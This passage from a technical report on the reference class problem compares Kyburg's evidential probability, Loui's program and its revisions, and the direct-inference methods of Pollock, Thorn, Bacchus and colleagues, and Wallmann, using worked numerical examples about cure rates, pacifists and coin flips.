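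Some of this bears on research in artificial intelligence, where logicians were studying inferences that a new premise can overturn. For example, someone who learns that Tweety is a bird may conclude that she flies, but has to withdraw the conclusion on learning that she is a penguin. These researchers had recognized specificity, but Kyburg had not seen the Bayesian rule in their work and thought it belonged there.

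### When neither class wins

Person 18 is a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists. These figures conflict and neither class is part of the other, so step 4 eliminates both classes. The proportion of pacifists among Republican Quakers would resolve the conflict, but we know only that it lies in [0, 1]. Unless there is another candidate class, the probability that person 18 is a pacifist is therefore [0, 1].

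Kyburg found it "not entirely unreasonable" that conflicting information should leave a person ignorant, but he also thought that one can sometimes do better. Loui's program does so by adding a new class. Suppose the Mets win between 40% and 80% of home games and between 30% and 70% of the games in which Hernandez bats. The new class is built in the way that Thorn later used for Robert, the south-facing third-floor resident. It consists of the pairs of one home game and one Hernandez game that have the same result. If the Mets win a proportion x of home games and y of Hernandez games, the proportion of wins among these pairs is

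xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)) = xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy).

For intervals, one applies the formula to the two lower ends and then to the two upper ends. This gives a lower end of .12/.54, or about .22, and an upper end of .56/.62, or about .90. The probability of a win is thus about [.22, .90], which is wider than the interval from either record. For the pacifist, the formula gives .18/.26, or about .69.

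The new class can defeat the old ones because of the Bayesian rule. In the full set of pairs, the first game is a win as often as home games are, and the second is a win as often as Hernandez games are. The pairs with matching results are a subset of that full set. A record of home games in which Hernandez bats can in turn defeat the new class, because each of those games paired with itself is a pair with matching results. If that record were [.1, .2], it would conflict with the combined figure of [.22, .90] and defeat it by specificity. If it were [.1, .95], it would contain [.22, .90], and the combined figure would stand.

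Loui describes the combined class as making "a kind of independence assumption". The arithmetic of the pairs assumes nothing, since it matches every home game with every Hernandez game. The assumption comes in when someone treats the next game, paired with itself, as a random member of the pairs with matching results. Odds make this easier to see. The formula multiplies the odds given by the two records, so 9 to 1 for Quakers and 1 to 4 for Republicans make 9 to 4 for person 18. This is the true proportion among Republican Quakers if three things hold:

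- Being a Quaker and being a Republican are independent among pacifists.
- They are also independent among people who are not pacifists.
- Half of the whole population are pacifists.

The third condition raises the same difficulty as Robert's case, where the answer depended on the rate of car ownership in the whole building. If only 10% of the population are pacifists and the first two conditions hold, the proportion among Republican Quakers is about .95 rather than .69. The formula suits baseball better, because every game has one winner and one loser, so the average team wins half its games. But it would still give misleading results for a team that wins far more than half.

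### Artificial classes

The narrowest class containing the next Mets game is the class of games identical to it. This class causes no problem in Kyburg's system. Nobody knows its rate in advance, so its interval is [0, 1], as it is for the class whose only member is Tom. That interval conflicts with no other, and the strength rule excludes the class whenever another surviving class has a narrower interval.

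Classes whose members' outcomes are mostly known cause worse trouble. Suppose the Mets have won 99 home games in the past. Those games and the next home game form a class of 100, at least 99 of which are wins, so the interval is [.99, 1]. All 100 are home games, so by specificity this class defeats the class of home games, and the probability that the Mets win appears to be at least .99. But the next game also forms a class with 99 past home losses, which gives [0, .01]. The two classes conflict and neither is part of the other, so once both are on the list, the procedure returns [0, 1]. Anyone who knew enough past outcomes could do this for almost any question, and frequencies would then almost never be of use.

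Kyburg guards against artificial reference classes with his approved list of predicates, which also keeps "member of {0, 1}" out of the definition of probability. Loui found that the program could manage with a language that forms new classes only by intersection, which means taking the members that several classes share. A later Rochester program likewise allows intersections but not unions or complements, so the user cannot build the class "the next game or one of these 99 wins", which is a union.

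The ban works only as long as nobody gives the artificial class a simple name. The program would accept "lucky games" as readily as "home games" if a user entered it with an interval of [.99, 1]. The ban also excludes some good classes. A physician with records on people who smoke or used to smoke has to enter that group as a basic class, and the rules give no reason for naming it but not the lucky games. So whoever draws up the list of predicates now makes some of the judgments that Reichenbach left to the physician. That is still an improvement, because the choice is made before any particular case comes up and applies to all cases alike.

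### What Loui's program showed about cost

Loui wanted to find out how much of Kyburg's system one needs, how much a computer can calculate and "how much is philosophical fat". Most of the work turned out to be finding the classes an individual belongs to and establishing which of them are part of others. Checking whether two intervals conflict takes only a few numerical comparisons, but showing that one class is part of another may take a proof. Loui's program therefore compares intervals first and looks for a proof only when they conflict. Once it finds that one class defeats another, it never considers the defeated class again.

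Even so, it attempted too many proofs. It began with the classes for which it had relevant statistics, tried to prove that the individual belonged to each, and then tried to prove that some were part of others. Loui came to prefer starting from the classes to which the individual is known to belong and working outward to the larger classes that contain them. This produces a list of the classes that each class can defeat, without a separate proof.

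The full language of set theory was also cumbersome. Loui had implemented expressions for sets of pairs with matching results, but found it more efficient to give each such set a plain name and enter its relations to other sets by hand. Loui also proposed an even simpler language, in which one can tell from the names alone which class defeats which. For example, one can combine the record of Gooden's home games with the record of Hernandez games, or combine the separate records for home games, Gooden games and Hernandez games. The first combination defeats the second, because each of the three classes in the second contains one of the two classes in the first.

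Loui concluded that the system handles the traditional problems "as advertised" but lacks locality. Any fact in the database may matter to a question, so a program can work out little in advance. Loui thought the system promising for diagnosis and identification, where avoiding errors matters more than speed. Loui's 1987 dissertation, *Theory and Computation of Uncertain Inference and Decision*, developed the implementation further and extended the system.

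The combination formula added more computation, because one can combine any selection of the candidate classes. In *An Evidential Probability Shell User's Manual for version 1.00*, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1990) report that the number of combinations grows as 2ⁿ for n classes. Ten unrelated classes have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty have over a million. The program they describe stops by default after 62,350 combinations, a limit that sixteen unrelated classes exceed. Choosing a winner then takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the length of the resulting list.

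### Revisions from 1983 to 2001

The rules that Loui programmed came mostly from *The Reference Class* (1983), in which Kyburg simplified the definition of a random member and answered puzzles that Spielman and Harper had raised about the 1974 system. By 1987 Kyburg had also accepted Loui's combination formula. He gave it up over the next few years, while his student Bülent Murtezaoğlu was writing the program in the 1990 manual. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg explain that they came up with "clear-cut counter examples" to the formula as a general method while writing and testing the code.

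One of the manual's sample runs suggests why the formula looked doubtful. An object belongs to four sets, whose intervals for some property are [.1, .2], [.5, .54], [.1, .53] and [.1, .6], and the second set is part of the first. The program offers four methods:

- With every possible combination on the list, it returns [.012, .665].
- If it applies specificity before forming combinations, it returns [.10, .57].
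- If it also drops every class whose interval contains a narrower one, it again returns [.10, .57], but faster.
- If it replaces combinations with the smallest interval that covers the conflicting ones, it returns [.10, .54].

No record gives a lower bound below .10, so a lower bound of .012 is hard to defend. The formula produces it by counting two records that each allow a rate of .10 as separate reasons to expect a low rate.

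Kyburg adopted the covering method in his 1991 paper *Evidential Probability*, which shares its title with a later chapter by Kyburg and Teng. When intervals conflict and no class defeats the others, the probability is the narrowest interval that covers conflicting ones and does not itself conflict with any relevant interval. In the pacifist example, this is [.2, .9]. The interval reflects only that the Quaker class gives .9 and the Republican class gives .2, with no grounds for choosing between them. It does not bound the proportion of pacifists among Republican Quakers, which could still be 0 or 1.

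Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1991), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, found this too cautious when some of the evidence is vague. In their example, an agent has found some soft red berries on a rainy day. The proportion that were good to eat was 70–90% for red berries, 70–75% for berries from the region, 30–50% for berries picked on rainy days, and 35–45% for soft berries. The agent doesn't know whether any of these classes is part of another. Kyburg's cover of these intervals is [.30, .90].

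The modified method keeps the narrowest interval and sets aside every interval that contains it. It then does the same with the narrowest interval left, and continues until every interval has been kept or set aside. The interval for the region, [.70, .75], eliminates the one for red berries, and the interval for soft berries, [.35, .45], eliminates the one for rainy days. The cover of the two kept intervals is [.35, .75]. The two methods differ more on the intervals [.3, .4], [0, .5], [.4, .7] and [.4, 1]. Kyburg's cover is [0, 1], which is useless, while the modified method gives [.3, .7].

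| Evidence | Loui's combination | Kyburg's 1991 cover | Modified cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaker .9, Republican .2 | .69 | [.2, .9] | [.2, .9] |
| Home games [.4, .8], Hernandez games [.3, .7] | [.22, .90] | [.3, .8] | [.3, .8] |
| The berries | [.56, .96] | [.30, .90] | [.35, .75] |
| [.3, .4], [0, .5], [.4, .7], [.4, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [.3, .7] |

Loui's method makes the berries look much safer than either cover does, because it multiplies the odds from their colour and their region. If most red berries grow in this region, multiplying them counts much the same evidence twice. The covers avoid this double counting, but they also give two independent pieces of good evidence no more weight than one.

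Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg describe each narrow interval that the modified method keeps as the opinion of a separate agent who knows only that interval and the vaguer ones that contain it. The cover is then a range that all the agents can accept. They concede that the agents would not hold these opinions if each knew what the others know. A better defence may be that the strength rule already lets [.3, .4] replace [0, .5] when those are the only two intervals. It is odd for [0, .5] to affect the result again just because a third record's interval conflicts with both.

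The late form of the theory, in the 2001 book with Teng, nevertheless kept the cautious answer. As Haenni and colleagues state the rules, they apply in a fixed order:

1. Richness: if two statements conflict, and one rests on a full joint distribution while the other rests on a marginal distribution, drop the one that rests on the marginal distribution.
2. Specificity: if two of the remaining statements conflict and one class is part of the other, drop the statement about the larger class.
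3. Strength: group the remaining intervals so that each group includes every interval that conflicts with any of its members. Find the smallest interval that covers each group. The narrowest of these covers is the probability.

The richness principle replaces the Bayesian rule. In the room of urns, it favours the joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of urn and colour in the two-stage trials, over the marginal distribution of colour alone, so the answer is still .745. The larger-sample rule is no longer a separate rule. Kyburg gave the same three principles in 2002, but called the last one precision.

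In the berry example, the intervals for red berries and for the region each conflict with those for rainy days and for soft berries. All four therefore belong to one group, and the answer is [.30, .90], as in 1991.

The order of the rules changes some answers. In another of the manual's sample runs, an object belongs to three sets: A, with the interval [.1, .2]; B, with [.3, .4]; and C, which is part of A, with [.15, .45]. C defeats A, and B agrees with C. In the 1990 program, as in Loui's, a defeated class can still block another. B conflicts with A and does not defeat it, so B is ruled out and the program returns C's interval, [.15, .45]. Under the 2001 rules, A is removed at the specificity step, before it is compared with B for strength, so the probability is B's interval, [.3, .4].

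This seems right, because anything that follows from being an A should already show up in the record for C. But the result depends on A and C conflicting. If C's interval were [.1, .45], it would contain A's interval, so specificity would not apply and A would remain on the list. A and B would then form a group, and the probability would be the cover of their intervals, [.1, .4]. Lowering the lower limit of C's interval by .05 lowers the probability's lower limit from .3 to .1, even though C's interval is not the probability in either case.

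## When the narrowest class is poorly known

A small change in one interval can alter the probability even when there are only two classes and one is part of the other. Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that a treatment cures exactly 90% of all patients. A new patient belongs to a subgroup with a rare gene, and doctors have so far treated ten people from that subgroup. What is the probability that the treatment will cure the new patient?

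The probability depends on how many of the ten people sampled from the subgroup recovered. If seven did, a common method gives a 95% confidence interval of about [.35, .93] for the subgroup's cure rate. This interval contains the broader class's rate of .90, so the strength rule gives .90. If six recovered, the interval is about [.26, .88], which does not contain .90. The classes then conflict, and the specificity rule gives [.26, .88].

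One patient has therefore changed the answer sharply. If a ticket pays $1 when the new patient recovers, Kyburg's theory allows a person to pay up to 90 cents for it with seven cures, but no more than 26 cents with six. The lowest price at which the person should sell it falls only from 90 cents to 88.

The answer also depends on the choice of 95%. At 99%, the interval for six cures is about [.19, .92], which contains .90 again. So a person who demands more certainty about the subgroup ends up with a more precise and more hopeful answer.

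Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, treats this as a general problem. He points out that we cannot simply ignore narrow classes with poor data. In personalized medicine, the narrowest class with reliable statistics is often too broad to be much use for diagnosis.

### Irrelevant until known to differ

Kyburg defended the strength rule with the example of a Mormon who applies for life insurance. The insurer knows the death rate in a broad class that includes the applicant. Kyburg (2013) argues that knowing the applicant is a Mormon makes that rate inappropriate only if the insurer also knows that the death rate among Mormons is different. The paper, *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*, dates from the early 1990s and went online after his death. For Kyburg, knowing that the two rates differ means having intervals for them that conflict.

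This is persuasive when there are few or no data on the subgroup. Everyone belongs to countless groups that nobody has studied, and if membership in one of them ruled out the broader rate, no rate would apply to anybody. A single observation shouldn't count for much either. If doctors have treated one person from the subgroup without success, the 95% interval is [0, .975], and Kyburg's rule sensibly keeps .90. But after two failures in two attempts, the interval is about [0, .84], and the rule replaces .90 with that interval, which is too wide to be of much use.

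Kyburg also defended the rule by counting models. The patient recovers in 90% of the models that fit the facts about the whole population. Adding the facts about the subgroup, with seven cures, shows only that the figure is between 35% and 93%, and "we already knew that". The new premises weaken the argument for .90 without supporting another number. He therefore counts only the models in which the subgroup's own rate is .90. He stresses that this does not add "the subgroup's rate is .90" to the body of knowledge, although the evidence is exactly as strong as it would be if that statement were true.

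Because there is no conflict, there must be models in which the subgroup's rate is .90. But in other models it is .70 or .50, and Kyburg does not explain why these should be excluded. A person who follows him will also bet on the new patient exactly as if the subgroup's rate were known to be .90.

The insurance example also differs from that of the ten patients in that the insurer has no figure for Mormons, whereas the doctors have a vague figure that leans in one direction. Seven cures in ten are about 4.6 times as likely if the subgroup's rate is .70 as they are if it is .90. The strength rule can't reflect this, since it uses only the end-points of the interval. This is Wallmann's second objection to the rule, after its instability.

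He illustrates it with an example from the statistician Mervyn Stone. The Ace Urn Company orders red balls 51% of the time, and in its Taiwan division the proportion is somewhere in [.01, .52]. Someone will draw a ball from an urn made in Taiwan and offers you a meal if you guess its colour correctly. Kyburg's rule gives red a probability of .51, so you should guess red. Stone and Wallmann would guess black, since almost all the possible values for the Taiwan proportion are below a half.

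Thorn's version leaves less room for doubt. A ball is in an urn of 100, and 51% of all the balls in the company's urns are red. You inspect the urn under a light that shows only which balls are white, and 49 are. At most 51 can be red, and there may be far fewer, since other colours are possible. Kyburg's interval for the urn is therefore [0, .51]. Because this contains .51, the probability that the ball is red stays at .51. With 50 white balls, the interval would be [0, .50], which excludes .51, so the broader figure would no longer be used.

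The instability gets worse with longer chains of classes. In one of Wallmann's examples, an individual belongs to five classes, each part of the one before. From the widest to the narrowest, the intervals are [.21, .22], [.2, .3], [.4, .8], [.19, .6] and [.2, .8]. The narrowest class defeats the fourth, the third then defeats the two widest, and the probability is [.4, .8]. If the lower end of the fourth interval rises by .01, to .2, that interval no longer conflicts with the narrowest. The fourth class then defeats the third, so the third no longer defeats the two widest, and the probability is [.21, .22].

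Kyburg could reply that any theory that accepts statements above some level of probability has a threshold, and that some cases will fall just to either side of it. Larger samples also make this less of a problem. With 70 cures in 100, the 95% interval is about [.60, .79], so nobody would use .90. But people most need a rule for weighing the two kinds of evidence when the sample from the narrow class is small.

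### Presuming that a subgroup is typical

John Pollock, an American philosopher who also worked on artificial reasoners, looked for a reason to expect the unknown rate in a subgroup to match the rate in the wider class. Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, starts with the sizes of subsets. About 99% of the subsets of a set of 10,000,000 things have between 4,996,000 and 5,004,000 members, because there are far more ways to choose about half the things than a much larger or smaller number. Similarly, if 90% of 100,000 patients recover, the recovery rate is between .88 and .92 in about 95% of all possible subgroups of 1,000 patients. The larger the subgroups, the more tightly their rates cluster around .90.

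Pollock's probabilities are proportions among all physically possible cases, of which there are infinitely many. Given some assumptions about how proportions behave in infinite sets, he shows that the rates in subclasses are within any chosen distance of the wider rate with probability 1. He then applies a principle he calls the statistical syllogism: if most Gs are Fs and this is a G, that is a reason to believe it is an F, though further information may defeat it. The result is a rule for unknown rates. If prob(A/B) = r, then, without information to the contrary, expect that

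prob(A/B & C) = r.

Suppose the probability that a 20-year-old male driver in Maryland has an accident within a year is .07. Nobody would change the figure on learning that his girlfriend's name is Martha. Pollock observes that the rule is equivalent, apart from one technical qualification, to assuming that A and C are independent among the Bs. Researchers routinely make such assumptions when they see no connection between two properties, so they should not object to his rule.

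Pollock calls the rule a kind of "principle of insufficient reason", an old name for the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Counting the subclasses assumes nothing about probabilities, but treating the subgroup at hand as if it were an ordinary member of the collection of all subclasses does assume indifference. Pollock also derives a presumption that prob(F/G) = .5 for any two properties about which we know nothing, where Kyburg's theory gives the interval [0, 1].

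He concedes that this presumption will nearly always fail in the cases that interest us. People ask how often Gs are Fs because they suspect a connection, and they seem to single out subgroups for the same reason. Doctors keep separate records for people with a certain gene because they think the gene might matter, but they have no such reason to record the names of patients' girlfriends.

The ten observed patients also pose a problem for Pollock's theory. On Thorn's account of that theory, data on a narrower class defeat the broader rate only if the two lead to inconsistent conclusions. If the sample supplies only an interval, six cures defeat the rate of .90 but seven do not, as in Kyburg's theory. Extending Pollock's counting of subclasses to the six-cure case would give .88, since nearly all the subclasses whose rates are at most .88 have rates very close to .88.

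### Accuracy and expected frequencies

Thorn argues that data can defeat the broader rate without contradicting it. His test is whether we know anything about the subgroup's rate that we would not know about an arbitrary subset of the same size. In the urn example, we know that at most 51 of the 100 balls are red, which we wouldn't know about any 100 of the company's balls, so the inspection defeats the figure of .51. By the same test, seven cures in ten defeat .90, because an arbitrary set of patients could have a cure rate above .93.

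Something then has to replace .90, and Thorn proposes the expected frequency, an average of the possible rates weighted by their probabilities:

E[%(T, R)] = Σ r × P(%(T, R) = r).

If the rate is known, the expected frequency is that rate. The expected frequency can be .90 even for the class whose only member is the patient.

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, gives an argument from accuracy for preferring the narrowest class. Suppose someone has to assign one credence v to the recovery of every member of a subgroup, because nothing known distinguishes them. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared distance between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. If the true cure rate is f, this average is

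f(1 − f) + (v − f)²,

which is lowest when v = f. If 70 patients in a subgroup of 100 would recover, a credence of .90 in each recovery scores .25 and a credence of .70 scores .21. Thorn proves that the subgroup's own rate does at least as well as any other single credence on every proper scoring rule. These are the rules on which people can never expect a better score by reporting a credence other than their own.

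The qualification about scoring rules is needed because the plain distance between credence and outcome favors a different policy. By that measure, a credence of .70 in this example has an average inaccuracy of .42 and a credence of 1 has .30, so the best policy is to be certain that everyone will recover. Thorn admits that this measure has some initial plausibility, and that his theorems may not persuade someone who likes it. Some people also have aims other than average accuracy. Wallmann mentions Jon Williamson, who wants to limit the worst possible loss and therefore picks the value in an interval that is closest to .5. For the ten patients, applying this rule to the interval from the subgroup alone would yield .5 whether six or seven had recovered, which is stable but makes no use of the 90%.

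When the subgroup's rate is unknown, the same theorems show that the expected frequency has the best expected accuracy. But as Thorn says, the strength of this argument depends on whether the probabilities used to calculate the expected frequency are the right ones. He gets them by counting subsets, as Pollock does. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are NCOs (non-commissioned officers). Bill belongs to its command unit, which has ten members, and either two or three of them are NCOs. The number of ten-member subsets with two NCOs is C(25, 2) × C(75, 8), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the number with three is C(25, 3) × C(75, 7). Subsets with two NCOs make up about .526 of these. The expected frequency, and so the probability that Bill is an NCO, is .2 × .526 + .3 × .474, or about .247. (Thorn prints .515 and .2485, apparently because of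 an arithmetic error.) If nothing is known about the command unit beyond its size, the method gives the company's rate of .25.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients in the earlier example, the treatment cures 900 of them, and 100 of the 1,000 belong to the subgroup. Thorn's method then gives about .89 if seven of the ten observed patients recovered and about .86 if six did. One patient no longer changes the answer much, but this is because the method makes little use of the observed patients. It uses them only to rule out very high and very low rates, and among the remaining rates it strongly favours those near .90.

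Wallmann gives several examples against the method. If the command unit's rate is .2 or .4, the expected frequency is about .27, but if the rate is .2 or .6, it falls to about .22, even though the higher possible rate has risen. Such a drop can be reasonable. We may expect a stranger to be taller if the options are 1.75 and 1.85 metres than if they are 1.75 and 2.25 metres, because so few people are 2.25 metres tall. But the weights are suspiciously extreme. If the rate is .2 or .7, counting subsets makes .2 about 156 times as probable as .7. In a company of 1,000 with a unit of 100, if the possible rates run from .20 to .40, the method gives .257, and raising the top of the range to 1 makes no difference. For large groups, then, Thorn's method gives nearly the same answers as the strength rule.

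Such weights allow little learning from the ten patients. If the subgroup is an arbitrary set of 100 out of the 1,000 patients, then observing ten of its members is the same as observing ten patients drawn from the 1,000. With seven cures among them, the other 990 include 893 whom the treatment would cure, so the new patient's probability of recovery is 893/990, or .902. With six cures it is 894/990, or .903, so worse results in the subgroup slightly raise the probability that its next member will recover.

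Thorn anticipates the objection that his method revives the principle of indifference. That principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, and nothing tells us which division to use. He therefore rejects inferences that divide up the set of all possible worlds, or any other infinite set. Where frequencies exist, they also give more accurate probabilities than indifference does. If the small, medium and large members of a group are in the ratio 1 : 8 : 1, the probability that a given member is large is .1, not the 1/3 that indifference among the three sizes would give. Thorn's method has the advantage that the subsets of a finite population can be counted in only one way. But it still treats the subgroup as no more likely to be one subset than another, and Pollock's concession about suspected connections seems to apply here too.

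### Counting possible worlds

Four computer scientists, Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller, used indifference openly. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, consider a domain of N individuals and every possible way for the properties named in the language to apply to them. Each such possibility is a world, and all worlds are equally probable. The degree of belief in a statement is the proportion of worlds in which it is true, among those that fit the knowledge base:

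(number of worlds where S and KB are true) / (number of worlds where KB is true).

The domain's size N is usually unknown but large, so they take the limit of this ratio as N grows. Statistical statements in the knowledge base are approximate ("about 90%"), so after taking that limit, they let the margin of approximation shrink to zero.

The method often gives the answer that a sensible choice of reference class would have given, but it does not choose one. If we know only that Eric has jaundice and that about 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, the method gives a degree of belief of .8 that he has hepatitis. It needs no list of permitted classes. Statistics for artificial classes, such as Eric together with the jaundiced patients who do not have hepatitis, are true in nearly all the worlds anyway, so adding them changes nothing. The method still uses informative statistics for a union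 of two groups. The authors' example is the disease Tay-Sachs, for which a single figure might cover babies from two distinct populations.

Bacchus and colleagues understand the motivation for the strength rule. If 70–80% of birds chirp and 0–99% of magpies do, they think it would be silly to conclude only that a magpie chirps with a probability in [0, .99]. If the upper limit were 1, everyone would ignore the figure for magpies. But they object that Kyburg looks for one piece of information to stand in for everything a person knows.

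For the ten patients, however, random worlds gives nearly the same answers as Kyburg's rules and Pollock's counting. Worlds in which the subgroup's rate is close to .90 vastly outnumber the rest, so the answer is .90 if the knowledge base contains the interval [.35, .93], and .88, the nearest value allowed, if it contains [.26, .88].

Entering the ten results one by one, instead of as an interval, makes matters worse. Each result makes some worlds more probable relative to others by a fixed factor, but the majority of worlds with a rate near .90 grows without limit as N grows. The answer is therefore .90 after six cures or seven, and it would be .90 even after ten failures. Similarly, in the hepatitis example, learning that another patient, Tom, has hepatitis leaves the figure for Eric at .8. That is reasonable because the rate among jaundiced patients is already known, whereas the subgroup's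 rate is not. The authors say that they concentrated on reasoning from statistics to individuals, and they treat learning as a separate and important question.

Bacchus and colleagues' use of indifference also makes some answers depend on the vocabulary. Suppose there are no statistics about a treatment. If the language has only the word "cured", the patient is cured in half the worlds, so the degree of belief in a cure is 1/2. If the language also has the word "improved", and everyone who is cured has improved, there are three possibilities for each patient: cured, improved but not cured, and neither. The degree of belief in a cure is then 1/3. This example has a finite set of worlds, the case for which Bacchus and colleagues defend indifference, whereas the best-known paradoxes involve infinite sets. Kyburg's answer would be [0, 1] with or without the new word.

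### How much real subgroups vary

Pollock, Thorn, and Bacchus and colleagues all conclude that the unknown rate in a narrow class is probably very close to the known rate in a broader one. Wallmann argues that this is false of the classes people actually use. Smoking rates in the United States vary strongly with sex, age, education and poverty, which would be almost impossible if these groups were like arbitrary subsets of the population. People pick out classes because they think the classes are causally relevant, and they are often right.

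He turns this into an argument from specificity. The patient's subgroup is one of all the subsets of patients, but it is also one of the much smaller collection of subsets that people use as reference classes. The smaller collection should take precedence. Wallmann calls the spread of rates within it the natural distribution, and he uses it as the prior in an ordinary Bayesian analysis of the data on the subgroup. If p*ᵢ is the proportion of such classes with rate vᵢ, and D is the observed sample, then

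P(rate = vᵢ given D) = p*ᵢ × P(D given vᵢ) / Σⱼ p*ⱼ × P(D given vⱼ),

and the probability that the new patient recovers is the average of the rates, weighted by these posterior probabilities.

Suppose the cure rate is .95 in half of the subgroups that doctors distinguish and .85 in the other half. Seven cures in ten patients are about twelve times as likely at a rate of .85 as at .95, so they raise the probability that the subgroup has the lower rate from .5 to about .93. The probability of recovery is then about .857, or about .852 with six cures.

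If the rates vary more smoothly, a convenient choice of prior works as though one had already seen m patients from the subgroup, 90% of whom recovered. After s cures in ten, the probability of recovery is then

(.9m + s) / (m + 10).

One more cure changes the estimate by 1/(m + 10), so it never jumps. The value of m is larger when subgroups differ less. It is about 100 if their rates typically lie within about .03 of .90, and about 10 if they typically lie within about .09.

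| Method | Seven cures | Six cures |
|---|---|---|
| Kyburg's rules | .90 | [.26, .88] |
| Thorn's expected frequency, subgroup of 100 in 1,000 | .89 | .86 |
| Random worlds, given the interval | .90 | .88 |
| Random worlds, given the ten results | .90 | .90 |
| Wallmann's method, m = 100 | .88 | .87 |
| Wallmann's method, m = 10 | .80 | .75 |

Wallmann's method is the only one in the table that gives the ten patients the right weight, provided that m is correct. He suggests finding the natural distribution either by collecting real cases of direct inference and comparing the rates in the subclasses with those in the wider classes, or by setting reasonable conditions, such as that the subclasses' rates should average out to the wider rate. He leaves this work to further research.

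This prior is a frequency that someone could measure, so it does not rest on indifference between possible rates. Kyburg accepted Bayes' theorem in such cases. If studies had established how cure rates vary between subgroups, his richness rule would presumably favour Wallmann's answer over both .90 and the subgroup's interval. Even if the studies showed only that m is between 10 and 100, the method Kyburg used for urns with inexact priors would give [.80, .88] after seven cures and [.75, .87] after six. These intervals seem better than either answer his rules give without such studies, and they do not jump between six cures and seven.

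Bayesian accounts of direct inference have a further difficulty. Wallmann and James Hawthorne argued in 2018 that, on such accounts, statements that seem innocent can stop a known frequency from fixing a person's credence. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) examines whether this problem comes from imprecise talk about probabilities of probabilities. The problem remains when it is stated in a rigorous theory of these higher-order probabilities.

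The natural distribution could cover subgroups of patients on this treatment, on similar treatments, or in medicine as a whole, and rates may vary by different amounts in each collection. They may vary more among subgroups that researchers write about than among those that doctors only keep records on, since a striking difference is a reason to publish. Wallmann's argument from specificity favours the narrowest collection, such as the subgroups defined by genes that affect how the body handles this drug. There may be only three or four such subgroups, so the natural distribution itself would be poorly known.

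## From a sample to a population without prior probabilities

Wallmann's method needs a record of how rates vary between subgroups, and often there isn't one, as with a coin of unknown make. Kyburg would not use a person's credences in its place. He argued that flipping the coin can still support a conclusion about its bias (its long-run rate of heads, which is .5 for a fair coin), because we know how samples in general behave.

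### One sample among many

A sample is representative if its frequency lies within a chosen distance, here .1, of the frequency in the population. Teddy Seidenfeld, an American philosopher and statistician, discusses a version of Kyburg's argument in which a coin lands heads 67 times in 100 independent flips. This sample is representative if and only if the coin's bias toward heads is between .57 and .77.

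We can calculate how often samples of 100 flips are representative, even though we can't tell directly whether this one is. If the bias is .5, a sample is representative when it has between 40 and 60 heads, which has a probability of about .965 by the binomial formula. If the bias is .501, a sample with 40 heads falls just outside the limit, so the count has to be between 41 and 60, and the probability drops to about .954, which is close to the minimum. Flips of a lopsided coin vary less, so the probability rises to .979 for a bias of .7 and .999 for a bias of .9. So whatever the bias is, at least about 95% of such samples are representative.

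This gives Kyburg what his definition of probability requires:

> (a) The bias is between .57 and .77 if and only if this sample is representative.
> (b) This is a sample of 100 flips.
> (c) %(representative, samples of 100 flips) = [.95, 1].
> (d) This sample is a random member of the samples of 100 flips with respect to being representative.

The probability that the bias is between .57 and .77 is therefore [.95, 1]. Although the conclusion is about a population, the reasoning is direct inference, from a class of samples to one member of that class.

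The doubtful premise is (d), because we also know that the sample contains 67 heads. It therefore belongs to a smaller class, the 100-flip samples from this coin that contain exactly 67 heads. Either all of these samples are representative or none are, and we don't know which, so the interval for this class is [0, 1]. That interval conflicts with no other, so the strength rule keeps [.95, 1]. The inference from sample to population thus depends on the same rule that let a cure rate of .90 among all patients override poor data on a subgroup. Anyone who rejects the rule in the case of the patients needs another reason to accept the inference about the coin.

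Premise (c) also depends on the flips being independent. If they came in identical pairs, 100 flips would carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, and for a coin with a bias of .5 only 88% of samples would be representative. Kyburg's argument doesn't need a prior distribution for the bias, but it still depends on knowledge of how flips behave.

### Building a confidence interval

Statisticians know the calculation as a confidence interval, a method that Neyman developed in the 1930s. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper written in the 1980s, describes the common version for a yes-or-no property. To build a 95% interval for the coin:

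1. For each possible bias, find a range of sample frequencies that will include the result at least 95% of the time if that is the true bias.
2. Flip the coin and note the frequency of heads.
3. Collect every bias whose range includes that frequency.

With a range of .1 on either side of each bias, 67 heads give the interval [.57, .77]. Statisticians more often choose ranges that miss at most 2.5% of results at each end, which gives about [.57, .76].

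The interval includes the true bias exactly when the sample falls in the range for that bias, which happens at least 95% of the time. If a thousand people each flip a different coin 100 times and build an interval, on average at least 950 of the intervals will include the bias of the coin that was flipped, even if the coins all have different biases. This guarantee applies to the method before anyone has seen a result. It does not by itself give the probability that a particular coin's bias is between .57 and .77, and Neyman refused to assign one.

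Kyburg thought the further step no stranger than saying that someone with one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery has a 1/1000 probability of winning. In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, he gives [.80, 1] as a 90% interval for 16 trials that all succeed. Since at least 90% of such experiments yield a result within the right range, he concludes that the probability is at least .9 that this one did. His report *Probabilistic Inference* adds that statisticians consider it bad form to say this about a particular case. He cites the statistician Allan Birnbaum's remark that, though we can learn not to say it, "it is hard to know what else to think". Calculating the interval does not settle whether a method's record justifies a belief about one of its results.

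Kyburg uses the 16 successes to show how much a prior can change this result. Suppose a person gives successes the probabilities from the purple-ball example, .01 for the first and .02 for the second given the first. By the same inequality as before, that person must give a probability of less than .00016 to a long-run success rate above .8. For 16 successes to raise that probability to .9, the person would have to think them about 58,000 times as probable if the rate is above .8 as if it is below, which Kyburg does not find very plausible. (He writes nearly six thousand, but his formula gives the larger figure.)

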